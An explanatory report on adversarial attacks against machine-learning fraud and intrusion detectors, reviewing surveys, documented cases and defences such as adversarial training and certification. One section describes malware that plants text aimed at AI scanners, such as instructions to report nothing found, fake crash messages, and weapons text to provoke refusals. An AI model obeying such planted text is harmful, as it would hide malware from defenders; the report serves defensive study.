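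*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems. Only 4.1% described a system that outsiders could attack with full access to the model, but 34.6% described one that outsiders could query without that access. The table compares the number of queries outsiders can make with the number needed by 11 published black-box evasion attacks.

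| Queries | Attacks that needed this many | Practitioners who allowed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | 19.1% |

Grosse and colleagues point out that most of the attacks fall in a query range that few practitioners reported. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on any system that allows more, and at least 24% of the practitioners allowed that many, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. The gap was clearer for poisoning. In 13 of 16 published poisoning attacks, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, but 71.6% of practitioners said outsiders had no access to their training data.

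The survey is weak evidence about banks in particular, because only 4.8% of the sample, about 13 people, worked in finance and insurance. The answers may also understate how exposed fraud detectors are. An engineer at a bank could truthfully report that outsiders have no query access, although every card payment is in effect a query. Grosse and colleagues warn that practitioners can report only the routes they know about. They add that an earlier survey of theirs recorded real cases of both evasion and poisoning.

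### Sorting demonstrations from crimes

Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a public list kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. They count a case as real-world if somebody intended harm and it happened outside academic research, to an organisation that did not want it. They give six reasons for doubting that a case qualifies or poses much risk:

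1. The attacker could reach the same goal more easily in another way.
2. The attack would not achieve what a real attacker wants.
3. The defender could largely prevent it with methods other than machine learning.
4. It took place only in an academic setting with prepared data.
5. Academics attacked a real or realistic system, but without malice.
6. Outsiders found the weakness and told the victim, who fixed it, and there may be no confirmed criminal use.

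The table shows which reasons they applied to each case.

| Case | Who was responsible | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus bypass | Outside researchers | 6 |
| ProofPoint spam-filter copy | Outside researchers | 2, 6 |
| Facial-recognition data left open online | The company's own configuration error | 6 |
| Fraud against a Chinese tax office | Criminals | 3 |
| Copying of a translation model | Academics | 2, 4, 5 |
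| Printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition | Academics | 1, 2, 4 |
| Sound that fools speaker verification | Academics | 2, 3, 4 |
| Copying of Google's search results | Microsoft, according to Google | None |

The Cylance case most closely resembles the evasion experiments. Cylance sold antivirus software that combined a learned detector with a list of trusted programs. Researchers studied a copy of the product and found that malicious files passed as harmless if they contained text associated with the trusted programs. Anyone could buy the product, so a criminal could have done the same, but Raff and colleagues list no confirmed criminal use.

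In the ProofPoint case, researchers noticed that the company's spam filter left information about its decisions in the emails it processed. They used this to train a surrogate model, found messages that fooled it, and transferred the attack to the real filter. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because the other parts of ProofPoint's system still worked. Even so, this was a real attack on a product that companies were using, and it followed the method that many laboratory studies assume.

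Only the tax-office case involved a proven theft. Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes (realistic AI-generated videos) to pass a facial-recognition check, then issued fraudulent invoices worth $77 million. Raff and colleagues object only that fingerprints or in-person registration would have prevented much of it. That is a good argument about how to defend such a system, but not a reason to doubt that the attack was real. The attack also differs from an adversarial example, because the criminals imitated a genuine face rather than making a small change that confused the model.

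None of the eight cases involved a payment-fraud model or a network intrusion detector. The selection may also have made criminal attacks look rarer than they are, because Raff and colleagues left out attacks carried out entirely by hand. If Apruzzese and colleagues are right that real attackers mostly guess, this rule excludes the most common kind of attack.

### Malware with a message for AI scanners

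MITRE's list is part of ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Since October 2025, the catalogue has graded each technique by the evidence for it, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a realistic exercise, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real attack. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies and names several large banks among the contributors, including JPMorganChase and Lloyds.

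MITRE ATLAS (2026) includes 13 cases added between December 2025 and March 2026, but they provide little evidence about fraud or network traffic because they all concern language models or the software agents built on them. It classes eight as exercises by researchers and five as incidents. Somebody tried to fool a detector in only one of the five incidents. The others involved malware that used a language model as a tool, or tampering with software that people use alongside AI assistants.

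That one case was Skynet, a piece of malware containing instructions for any AI model examining it to report that it had found nothing. Check Point, a security company, found the file in June 2025. ATLAS calls it an incident, but the program was unfinished and displayed the files it collected instead of sending them to anyone. The planted text did not work on the models that Check Point tested, and Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) says the malware author's motives are a matter of speculation.

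Later examples came from working operations. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes scripts found in March 2026 that contained text meant to convince automated AI reviewers that the code was harmless. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, reports that at least one spyware developer added passages about nuclear and biological weapons, apparently so that a language model would refuse to analyse the file. Schneier quotes an analysis which found that this tactic could disrupt poorly designed AI tools but would not stop conventional detection.

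SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a more elaborate example, a program for stealing data from Apple computers that the security company links to North Korea with high confidence. The program contains 38 false system messages about crashes, full disks and expired sessions, intended to make an AI model analysing the file treat its own tools as broken and stop. SentinelLABS reports no test of whether this works. The entry in the OECD's incident database, *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), describes the messages as causing AI tools to misread or abandon the analysis. However, an AI system wrote that summary, and the SentinelLABS analysis supports only the claim that the messages were intended to disrupt AI analysis.

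Three of these four reports come from companies that sell security products and benefit from publicity about new threats. But SentinelLABS published the digital fingerprints of the files in its report, so other analysts can find and check them. Together, the reports are good evidence that some malware authors now expect an AI model to examine their work and try to mislead it. However, they targeted tools that analyse files and code, not models that score payments or traffic flows.

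### Why the lack of cases proves little

When an attacker evades a detector, there is no alert to investigate. A bank may learn weeks later from a cardholder that a payment was fraudulent, but the payment record won't show why the thief chose that shop and that amount. A €90 supermarket purchase looks the same whether the thief guessed, followed a tip from another criminal or used a surrogate model. Banks and other companies also have little reason to publish the details, which could embarrass them and help other attackers.

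If each deliberate attack on a bank's model had a 2% chance of ever becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of 20 attacks in a year would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With 200 attacks, it would be about 2%. The lack of reports would then be fairly good evidence against hundreds of attacks a year but almost no evidence against a few dozen. The evidence would be weaker still if victims were more secretive or didn't recognise the attacks.

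Criminals can also exploit a brittle model without knowing that it exists. Suppose 500 thieves each try a different kind of payment, and 2% of these kinds reliably get past the model. Ten thieves will succeed and carry on, and others will copy them. Together they have searched the model for a weakness, though each made only one guess, and security staff would see only a new trend in fraud.

Software can do the same kind of search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best ones, without calculating gradients. Square Attack did the same with financial records in FraudBench. The finding that criminals don't compute gradients is therefore little evidence of whether brittle models cost banks money.

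### Are automated tools probing the banks?

A claim that automated tools probe a bank's controls and adapt to them can mean several things, some much better supported than others. Criminals have long used scripts to try large numbers of stolen cards with small purchases. This is automated probing, but its usual purpose is to find out which cards still work, which doesn't require learning anything about the fraud model.

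Apruzzese and colleagues report that bots and scripts continually target Facebook, which is why the site's first layer of defence looks for automation. They don't report bots that work out the weaknesses of a particular model and adjust their posts to exploit them.

Attackers also use language models to automate other parts of their work. In July 2025, Ukrainian authorities reported malware called LAMEHUG, which they attributed to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian state. According to MITRE ATLAS, the malware used a language model to write commands while running on infected computers. Varying the commands may make the malware harder to detect, but the ATLAS entry does not describe any testing against a detector or learning from the results.

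A bank would need records of linked attempts to show that a tool was adapting to its fraud model. If it refuses a €400 payment and then sees attempts of €300, €200 and €100 on other cards from the same device, the source might be a program that learns from refusals or a script with a fixed list of falling amounts. The bank could tell them apart after it accepts a payment, because a learning program should stay near the accepted amount, while the script would move on to the next amount on its list. A person entering payments by hand could also behave like the learning program, so the bank would need the timing and number of attempts to show that software was responsible.

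None of the cases described here includes such records from a bank. Reinforcement learning worked very well against a simulated fraud detector, and criminals can obtain capable AI tools, so this kind of attack is plausible. But a security company's statement that attackers "adapt" is weak evidence unless the company shows how the attempts changed in response to the model's decisions.

### When the customer makes the payment

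In some frauds, the criminal deceives the customer instead of attacking the model. The criminal may call pretending to be from the bank's security team, or pose as a builder and email new account details for an invoice. The customer then sends the money. This is called authorised payment fraud because the real customer approves the transfer, normally from their usual device and with the correct password.

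Suppose that among 10,000 transfers of a few thousand euros to new recipients, 20 are scams and the rest are for things like cars and building work. If the bank can't distinguish the scams from the other transfers using its data, the correct risk score for each transfer is 0.2%. A bank that flags payments with a risk above 30% will let all of them through, even though the model has scored them correctly. To catch the 20 scams, staff would have to check all 10,000 transfers, or 500 for each scam.

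Making the model less brittle wouldn't help here, because nobody has altered a suspicious payment to make it look normal. The bank would need other information, such as whether several unrelated customers have recently started paying the same new account.

Some scams combine the two methods. If the caller persuades the victim to send five payments of €900 because a single €4,500 payment would raise an alert, the caller is evading the model as well as deceiving the victim. The same is true if the caller picks an amount they know has worked at that bank before. The bank's records would show only the payments, so investigators would have to ask the victim what the caller said.

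Total fraud losses are therefore a poor measure of attacks on models. They can rise because phone scammers have become more persuasive, even if the detector is as accurate as before on payments made with stolen cards.

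## Which changes to the model make it harder to evade?

A defender can train a detector on disguised attacks, restrict how it uses the features that attackers control, or add a second detector that looks for signs of tampering. Researchers have reported large gains from each approach, but some tested only attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. Those gains can disappear once the attacker knows what has changed.

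### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on past events. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has altered each event in the most harmful way:

min over θ: average of [ max over x′ in A(x) of loss(f_θ(x′), y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, and A(x) is the set of records the attacker could turn event x into. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is training. In practice, software attacks the current model, adds the altered records to the training data with their correct labels, updates the weights and attacks again. It has to repeat the attack because records that evade the model before an update may not evade it afterward.

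The choice of A(x) determines what the model learns to resist. Suppose a linear detector gives a fraudulent payment a score of +0.6 and flags anything above zero. The absolute values of its weights add up to 2 for the features a thief can change and 8 for the features describing the card's history. If the thief can move each changeable feature by 0.1, the score falls by at most 0.2, to +0.4, and the detector still catches the payment. If the training software moves every feature by 0.1, the score can fall by 1.0, to −0.4. Training then counts the payment as a missed fraud, even though no thief could disguise it that well, and shrinks the weights on the card's history. This weakens useful evidence without making the detector harder to evade.

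Impossible records cause a similar problem. If the software lowers a loan's instalment without changing the amount borrowed, the model learns to resist attacks that use impossible loans but may remain vulnerable to realistic ones.

A defender could also remove every feature the attacker can change. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measured how this affects accuracy. For a detector of automated Twitter accounts, accuracy hardly changed, falling from 77.5% to 77.3%. On the IEEE-CIS payments, removing three features (card type, email domain and device type) reduced it from 75.5% to 68.5%. On home-loan applications it fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, where guessing gives about 50%. If another defence, such as adversarial training, leaves a model less accurate than removing the features would, the defender should remove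 them instead.

### Following a change from the payment to the features

*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, developed at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, that updates the features computed from a payment when the payment is changed. For example, if a card has spent €1,200 in the past hour, including a current payment of €100, halving that payment lowers the total to €1,150. The effect of changing the payment's time is harder to calculate, because different earlier payments may then fall within the hour. Recalculating the totals exactly would be too slow during training, so the software estimates them, using hourly averages for busy merchants and small prediction models for individual cards.

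Melo and colleagues limited the attacker by cost, after interviewing fraud experts about which changes are hard to make.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Different network address | 3 |
| False location | 4 |
| Different time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Different amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

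A budget of 30 therefore covers the largest change in amount and a false location, but not a new card. Melo and colleagues describe the costs as illustrative.

One study used about 34 million online card payments from a payment network, 1.2% of them fraudulent, to test a method that trains a model on disguised frauds. The model used boosted trees rather than a deep network, and about 250 of its features came from a production system. The software disguised 5% of the frauds in the training data, updated the model, and repeated both steps until performance settled. The final test used payments from six later weeks and new attacks on each model.

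Under moderate attacks, the ordinary model lost about 30% of its performance, and adversarial training prevented this drop. Performance is measured as the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, up to a rate of 1%, the range where a bank would normally operate. Under the most aggressive attacks, the ordinary model did no better than guessing, while the adversarially trained models were much more robust. Without an attack, the adversarially trained models performed 4% to 7% worse than the ordinary one, and those trained on the strongest attacks lost the most. The ordinary model caught 58% of frauds at a 1% false-positive rate, so a 7% loss would reduce this to about 54% if recall fell in proportion.

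Training with a larger budget did not always give more protection. A model trained with a budget of 30 withstood small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets. Budgets of 65 and 82 gave similar results, partly because both allow the same kinds of change.

The attacker in this test was a search program that received the fraud score after every attempt, an advantage most thieves don't have. But it could only make changes from the list used in training, which does not include buying from a different kind of shop. A thief who found a change outside the list could do better than these results suggest.

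### Three simple defences on public data

Zeng and colleagues compared adversarial training with clipping extreme values and with combining several models. The table gives the PR-AUC under attack. On the first three datasets, the attack followed FraudBench's most realistic protocol, which allows only changes that fit the mutability mask and the data's rules. The anonymised 2013 card payments have no such rules.

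| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| 2013 card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training worked best on Lending Club, where it tripled the neural network's score under attack, from below the 0.200 of a random ranking to slightly above the 0.308 that the undefended network scored without an attack. On IEEE-CIS the improvement was only a little larger than the variation between runs, but the attack had also done less damage there, lowering the undefended network's score only from 0.433 to 0.412.

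The trained network's 0.453 under attack on IEEE-CIS is also higher than the undefended network's score without an attack. An attack should not improve a ranking, so training on altered records probably improved ordinary detection too, and part of the gain may have little to do with robustness. The defence results omit the trained network's scores without an attack, which would separate the two effects and show whether the defence made ordinary detection worse.

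Clipping replaces any value more than three standard deviations from the mean with the value at that limit. It had little chance of stopping this attack, which moved each feature by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. For example, a value could fall from 1.0 to 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, which is well within the limit. Clipping also lowered the scores on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, perhaps because extreme values, such as very large purchases, help identify fraud.

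The ensemble averages the fraud probabilities from a logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network. Averaging helps if a record that fools one model still gets confident, correct predictions from the others, but on IEEE-CIS the ensemble ranked payments no better than chance. Its score of 0.030 is hard to compare with the neural network's because it probably comes from a different attack. The same ensemble scored 0.063 under an unrestricted Square Attack, and a more restricted attacker should do less damage. Zeng and colleagues present the ensemble as a comparison between models, not as a defence of the neural network. The ensemble's lead on the 2013 card payments is weak evidence too, because that test set contains only about ten frauds.

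### From more than half to 3%

Alatawi reports a much larger improvement in intrusion detection. The experiment used 6.3 million flow records from NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several public datasets and covers 20 kinds of attack. Alatawi trained fifteen models, then altered the malicious records with eight attack methods, six that use gradients or related calculations and two that use only a model's outputs. Alatawi ran all eight against the same undefended neural network, which served as a surrogate, and then tested the altered records on the other models.

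When the test included the altered records, the undefended models' average recall fell from 87% to 67%. The surrogate's recall fell from 92% to 57%, and a random forest's from 97% to 65%. The most damaging methods were the fast gradient sign method, its multi-step version PGD, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that moves a record across the model's decision boundary.

Alatawi compared three defences. The first combined ordinary models by voting or by training another model on their outputs. The second retrained individual models on altered records. The third combined many boosted-tree models, all trained on altered records.

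| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 41% in the abstract, 56% in the results |
| Ordinary ensembles | 52–60% |
| Adversarially trained single models | 25% |
| Adversarially trained ensemble | 3% |

The 56% fits the other figures better. The test set contained 230,879 ordinary malicious flows and 205,224 altered ones. Average recall fell from 87% to 67% when the altered flows were added, so the models must have missed about 56% of them. The improvement was therefore probably larger than the drop from 0.41 to 0.03 reported in the abstract.

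The defences also differed in which attacks they stopped. Training single models on altered records reduced PGD's success rate to 5% but left one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack at 39%. Ordinary ensembles reduced that version to 9% but left PGD at 98%. The adversarially trained ensemble completely stopped seven of the eight methods, but ZOO, which estimates gradients from a model's outputs, still succeeded 27% of the time.

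Alatawi summarises each model with a Robustness Index:

RI = (balanced accuracy + F1 score − attack success rate + 1) / 3

The adversarially trained ensemble scored 0.98 out of 1 on the index. But the index can understate a serious weakness, because letting 30% of altered attacks through directly lowers a model's score by only 0.1. The ensemble's balanced accuracy, averaged over harmless, ordinary malicious and altered malicious flows, was also 0.98. That average would allow a false-positive rate of up to about 6%, which would overwhelm the staff of a busy network.

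The eight attacks targeted the undefended surrogate and never queried the finished ensemble, so none took account of the defence. The same eight methods also produced the altered records for both training and testing. Because the ensemble learned "adversarial" as a separate label, it could succeed by recognising the marks these methods leave.

Such marks probably exist, because a further model that Alatawi trained could identify with 97% accuracy which of the eight methods had altered a flow. Some of the marks may be impossible values, since the attacks changed feature values directly without following protocol rules. The experiment is strong evidence that a detector can learn to recognise known attack methods, but it does not test an attacker who uses a new method or targets the ensemble itself. Alatawi also limits the conclusion to the attacks and setting in the study.

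### Making a disguise cost more than it earns

A thief should be willing to spend more to disguise a €2,000 fraud than a €50 one. Kireev and colleagues built this into adversarial training. Their simpler version gives every attack the same budget ε, so the cost of turning x into x′ must satisfy

c(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The other version ties the budget to what the attacker stands to gain:

c(x, x′) ≤ gain(x) − τ,

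where τ is the smallest profit for which the attacker would bother. If τ is €100, a thief would spend up to €1,900 disguising the larger fraud and would not attempt the smaller one. Training with a fixed budget of €10 would prepare the model for the same cheap disguises in both cases.

In the IEEE-CIS payment data, the attacker could change only the card type, email domain and device type. With those changes, the attacker could get nearly every record past an undefended TabNet network, for an average profit of $125 per success.

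Training with a fixed budget worked when the defender had guessed the attacker's budget correctly. The attacker then had to spend more than that budget to have much success. A model trained for a budget of 10 gave little protection against an attacker with a budget of 1,000. On the home-loan data, fixed-budget training hardly helped against an attacker seeking profit, and in one case it increased the attacker's profit.

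Training based on the attacker's gain helped against both kinds of attacker. On the home-loan data, even a mild version reduced the attack's success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. But when Kireev and colleagues sought stronger protection for the payment models by training them for a fixed budget of 30, accuracy fell so far that removing the three changeable features would have been better.

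The tests attacked the defended models directly, using a search through valid combinations of feature values. Training had used a faster, gradient-based approximation, so the test attack was different from the one used in training. However, the search treats the changeable features as independent, and the defender has to estimate the attacker's costs. Underestimating them is safer than overestimating them, because a model that resists cheap changes will also resist an attacker who has to pay more for the same changes.

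### When adding more cannot help

An attacker can sometimes hide malicious material by surrounding it with harmless material, as the researchers who fooled Cylance's antivirus software did. Incer, Theodorides, Afroz and Wagner proposed a defence against this in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). A monotonic model can never lower its score when a feature increases:

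if x ≤ x′ in every feature, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

If a model's maliciousness score never falls when a feature increases, attackers who can only increase features can't turn a detected attack into an undetected one. This holds for any attack method, even if the attacker knows the whole model.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that common features such as histograms usually fail the condition on the features. If a histogram records the share of a file in each category, adding to one category lowers the share of the others. In network traffic, padding and dummy packets can only raise the total numbers of bytes and packets. But small dummy packets lower the mean packet size, and waiting lowers the bytes per second. A detector that relies on those two features would lose the guarantee even if the model were monotonic.

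Payments fit the condition less well, because a thief can lower the amount as well as raise it. A monotonic model could still be useful. If the score never falls as the amount rises, a thief who changes only the amount has to steal less to lower the score.

The drawback is that a monotonic model can't treat a high value as a sign of innocence. Suppose a company's nightly backup sends 500 GB, while data thieves usually send about 50 GB. An ordinary model can learn that the 50 GB transfers are more suspicious. A monotonic model that uses only the size has to score the backup at least as high as the theft, so it either raises a false alarm every night or misses the thief. To avoid this, the defender has to add a feature that identifies the backup and that an intruder can't imitate.

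### Certificates for network traffic

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit would alter a model's answer for a particular input. Randomised smoothing produces certificates by adding random noise to the input many times and letting the model vote on the noisy copies. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight guarantee for this method. The majority answer stays the same for any change smaller than

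R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a deliberately low estimate of the probability that the model gives the majority answer on a noisy copy, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input feature. If σ is 0.25 and p is 90%, the radius R is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32.

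*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applied this to language models that classify flow records. It added noise only to features that an outside attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes and control flags. One dataset has 14 of these. If each can change by up to 0.05 on a normalised scale, the total change is at most 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19, which is within the radius of 0.32.

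At that limit, the models gave correct, certified answers for 55% to 100% of flows in two datasets. Adding noise to every feature worked worse, because a model's predictions then conflicted so often that it gave no answer for up to 68% of flows. The models also needed training on noisy flows, without which certified accuracy ranged from 14% to 57%. On a third dataset, certified accuracy was at most 24% with the usual amount of noisy training, but a larger amount raised it to 76% for one model and 69% for another.

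The guarantee covers every attack method, but only a small range of changes. A control flag is either on or off, so switching one is a change of 1. The median radius was between 0.45 and 0.96, depending on the noise, so for at least half of the flows the guarantee does not cover switching a single flag. The guarantee also leaves out features that attackers influence indirectly. In one dataset these include the average gap between packets in both directions, which an intruder can change by waiting.

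Each certificate requires 220 runs of the language model and has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying every flow on a server that handles 500 flows a second would take 110,000 runs a second, so a company could probably certify only a sample of its traffic.

*BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tries to make certificates fit network traffic better by adapting the noise to each feature, because packet counts and delays vary in different ways. This gave tighter guarantees for three systems, including Kitsune. The certificate can show how close a flow is to the model's boundary, but it still applies only to the area around that flow.

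In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) certify models against padding, delays and inserted dummy packets, all changes an intruder can actually make. In tests with six models and two datasets, they report stronger guarantees than three earlier methods and very little loss of performance on ordinary traffic. They also add an anomaly detector, because the certificate covers only small changes and larger ones are more likely to look abnormal. The detector has no such proof, so it still needs testing against an intruder who knows about it.

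### Looking for signs of tampering

A defender can also leave the original model unchanged and add a detector for altered inputs. Bunzel and Siwakoti designed two such detectors for network traffic altered by PANDA, the framework that turns packets into images and changes only the packets' timing.

Both use autoencoders, neural networks that compress an input and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal traffic makes larger errors on unfamiliar traffic. One of the detectors measures how much of the error falls in the part of the image that records timing:

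S = error in the timing columns / total error

The detector raises an alert if S is at least 0.16. For traffic involving internet-connected cameras, S averaged about 0.04 before the traffic was altered and 0.32 afterwards. Overall, the detector missed 111 of 39,058 altered samples and raised false alarms on two of 39,058 unaltered ones. But it caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service scans involving one smart light bulb.

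The other detector reads the packet timings directly. It caught 1,323 of 1,342 altered samples and raised one false alarm. The abstract reports at least 0.99 for every measure, but this detector's recall was 0.986.

This detector examined traffic that had been saved and read back, which is more realistic than examining images in memory. But saving had already removed most of the disguise in Bunzel and Siwakoti's example, and the original intrusion detector might have caught such traffic anyway. The 98.6% result therefore shows that the detector can recognise traces of tampering, but not that it can catch attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

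Bunzel and Siwakoti assume that the attacker doesn't know about either detector. An attacker who did could make smaller timing changes or alter something else. For one type of altered attack, S was about 0.19. If the timing error was 19 out of a total error of 100, adding 20 units of error elsewhere would lower S to 19/120, or about 0.158, just under the threshold. The added error might make the original detector more likely to flag the attack, so the attacker would have to evade both detectors at once. Bunzel and Siwakoti leave this test to future work.

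### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Testing a defence only against older attacks can make it look more effective than it is. Suppose a model flags payments above €200, and a researcher collects 100 frauds disguised as payments of €199. The defender lowers the limit to €190 and tests the new model on the same 100 frauds. The attack success rate falls from 100% to zero. But a thief who tries €189 still gets through every time, so the thief loses €10 per payment and the model is as brittle as before.

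A defence can also interfere with an attack's calculations without removing the weakness, much as the zero gradients of decision trees do. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on some form of this effect. New attacks designed to get around it defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

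A defence prepared with a weak attack may give little protection against a stronger one. Djilani and colleagues found this when they used only gradient attacks to prepare a foundation model's context.

A good adaptive test attacks the whole defended system, including any tampering detector, and uses at least one attack method not used in training. It also raises the limit on the attacker's changes until the attack succeeds almost every time. With no limit, an attacker could replace a malicious record with a harmless one, so a success rate that stops rising before then usually points to a fault in the attack, as it probably did in *Foe for Fraud*.

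The table ranks the evidence by how well it meets this standard. The two guarantees come first because they cover every attack within their limits.

| Defence | Did the test account for an attacker who knows the defence? | Main result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic model | Yes, by proof, if attackers can only raise features | Additions cannot hide an attack | High values can't count as signs of innocence |
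| Smoothing (Li) | Yes, by proof, within a small radius | 55–100% of flows certified on two datasets | 220 model runs per flow |
| Feedzai's training (Melo and colleagues) | Mostly, with new attacks on each trained model | Prevented a drop of about 30% | 4–7% of performance |
| Cost-aware training (Kireev and colleagues) | Mostly, with a different search from the one used in training | Up to 40% fewer successes at no cost in accuracy | None to severe, depending on the budget |
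| FraudBench's training (Zeng and colleagues) | Partly, with the training attack repeated | 0.105 to 0.316 on Lending Club | Not reported |
| Adversarially trained ensemble (Alatawi) | No | About 56% to 3% attack success | Possibly many false alarms |
| Tampering detectors (Bunzel and Siwakoti) | No | 99.7% and 98.6% of altered samples caught | Three false alarms in total |

The most impressive percentages are at the bottom of the table. For a bank, Melo and colleagues have the best evidence, because they used real payments, tested on later weeks and ran a new attack against each trained model. Kireev and colleagues changed the attack more between training and testing, but their payment experiment let the attacker alter only three features.

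Alatawi's ensemble may be more robust than its place in the table suggests. A stronger test would be fairly simple, because Alatawi has published the code and HopSkipJump, one of the eight methods in the study, could attack the finished ensemble directly using only its predictions.

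## When is a robust model worth its cost, and what else protects the system?

A robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary events, so it is worth using only if it prevents enough attacks to make up for those mistakes. Melo and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced ordinary performance by 4% to 7% on real card payments. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should not accept such a loss, because attacks on their models are rare and other protection is cheaper. They make exceptions for banks, governments, and companies whose models end up inside other companies' software.

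### How much accuracy is robustness worth?

Raff and colleagues compare the average cost of errors under two models. The ordinary model has accuracy A and the robust one has accuracy A − z, so z is the accuracy a company gives up. Attacks make up a share p of everything the model scores. An ordinary error costs c_n and an error on an attack costs c_a. The two models cost the same when

c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z).

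On the left, every attack beats the ordinary model. On the right, attacks beat the robust model only as often as it makes mistakes in general. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = c_a p A / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a p).

The paper's simplified equations contain errors (one is missing a z and another has a wrong sign), but its worked example agrees with this formula. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of events are attacks and all errors cost the same, the company can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. The table shows how this limit changes with the number and cost of attacks.

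| Share of events that are attacks | Equal costs | Attack error costs 10 times as much | Attack error costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 points | 0.09 points | 0.94 points |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.94 points | 8.6 points |
| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 48 points |

In the bottom right corner, a robust model that is right only 47% of the time would be as good as the ordinary one. Even a coin toss would do better than the ordinary model, because it would stop half of the attacks and the ordinary model is assumed to stop none.

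That assumption is too pessimistic for most attackers. Raff and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. Their assumption about the robust model is probably too optimistic, because a model can be accurate on ordinary events and still fail on most attacks. Let s₀ be the share of attacks that beat the ordinary model and s₁ the share that beat the robust one. The limit is then

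z = (c_a / c_n) × (p / (1 − p)) × (s₀ − s₁).

If 1% of events are attacks and robust training lowers the attackers' success rate from 33% to 13%, it stops attacks that would have succeeded in 0.2% of events. If a missed attack costs the company as much as a false alarm, robust training is worth using only if it lowers accuracy on legitimate events by less than about 0.2 percentage points. If a missed attack costs 100 times as much, the limit rises to about 20 points.

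Raff and colleagues also estimate that an ordinary model costs between $40 and $100,000 to train and that a robust one can need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. The extra computing matters a great deal for a large model but much less for the small networks that score payments. If ordinary training cost $100 and robust training cost 1,000 times as much, a bank that scored 100 million payments before retraining would pay about a tenth of a cent more per payment.

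### Why overall accuracy misleads for fraud

A detector that never raises an alert stops no attacks, yet its accuracy on the 2013 card data is 99.83%. Putting it into the first formula as a robust model would make it appear to stop 99.83% of attacks.

Overall accuracy also gives a false alarm and a missed fraud the same weight. A fall of 0.1 percentage points over a million payments could mean 1,000 more false alarms or 1,000 more missed frauds. If a false alarm costs €5 and a missed fraud €95, the extra false alarms would cost €5,000 and the extra missed frauds €95,000.

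*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* avoids this problem by pricing the two errors separately:

cost = c_FP × false positives + c_FN × false negatives.

If its fraud probabilities are accurate, a bank should flag a payment when the probability of fraud is above c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), which is 5% with the costs above. The paper swaps the two costs in this formula, which would raise the threshold to 95% and let most fraud through.

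In tests on credit-default data, the paper's small white-box changes raised the expected loss on a set of loans by about 5%. Expected loss depends on each loan's probability of default, so if the attacked model supplies that probability, the figure can rise without the lender losing any more money. A bank deciding whether to pay for robustness needs to know how much money it would lose with each model.

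### Protection outside the model

A company can also make attacks harder without changing the model. Raff and colleagues recommend restricting who can get predictions, adding hand-written rules, limiting how long a successful attack stays useful, and checking a random sample of predictions. The table covers these and some related measures.

| Measure | What the attacker loses | Cost to honest users | How it could fail |
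|---|---|---|---|
| Signals the attacker can't set, such as a card's history | Control over part of the input | The company holds more data about them | The attacker takes over the victim's account or device |
| Independent rules | The chance to win by fooling the model alone | Some legitimate events break a rule | The attack stays within every limit |
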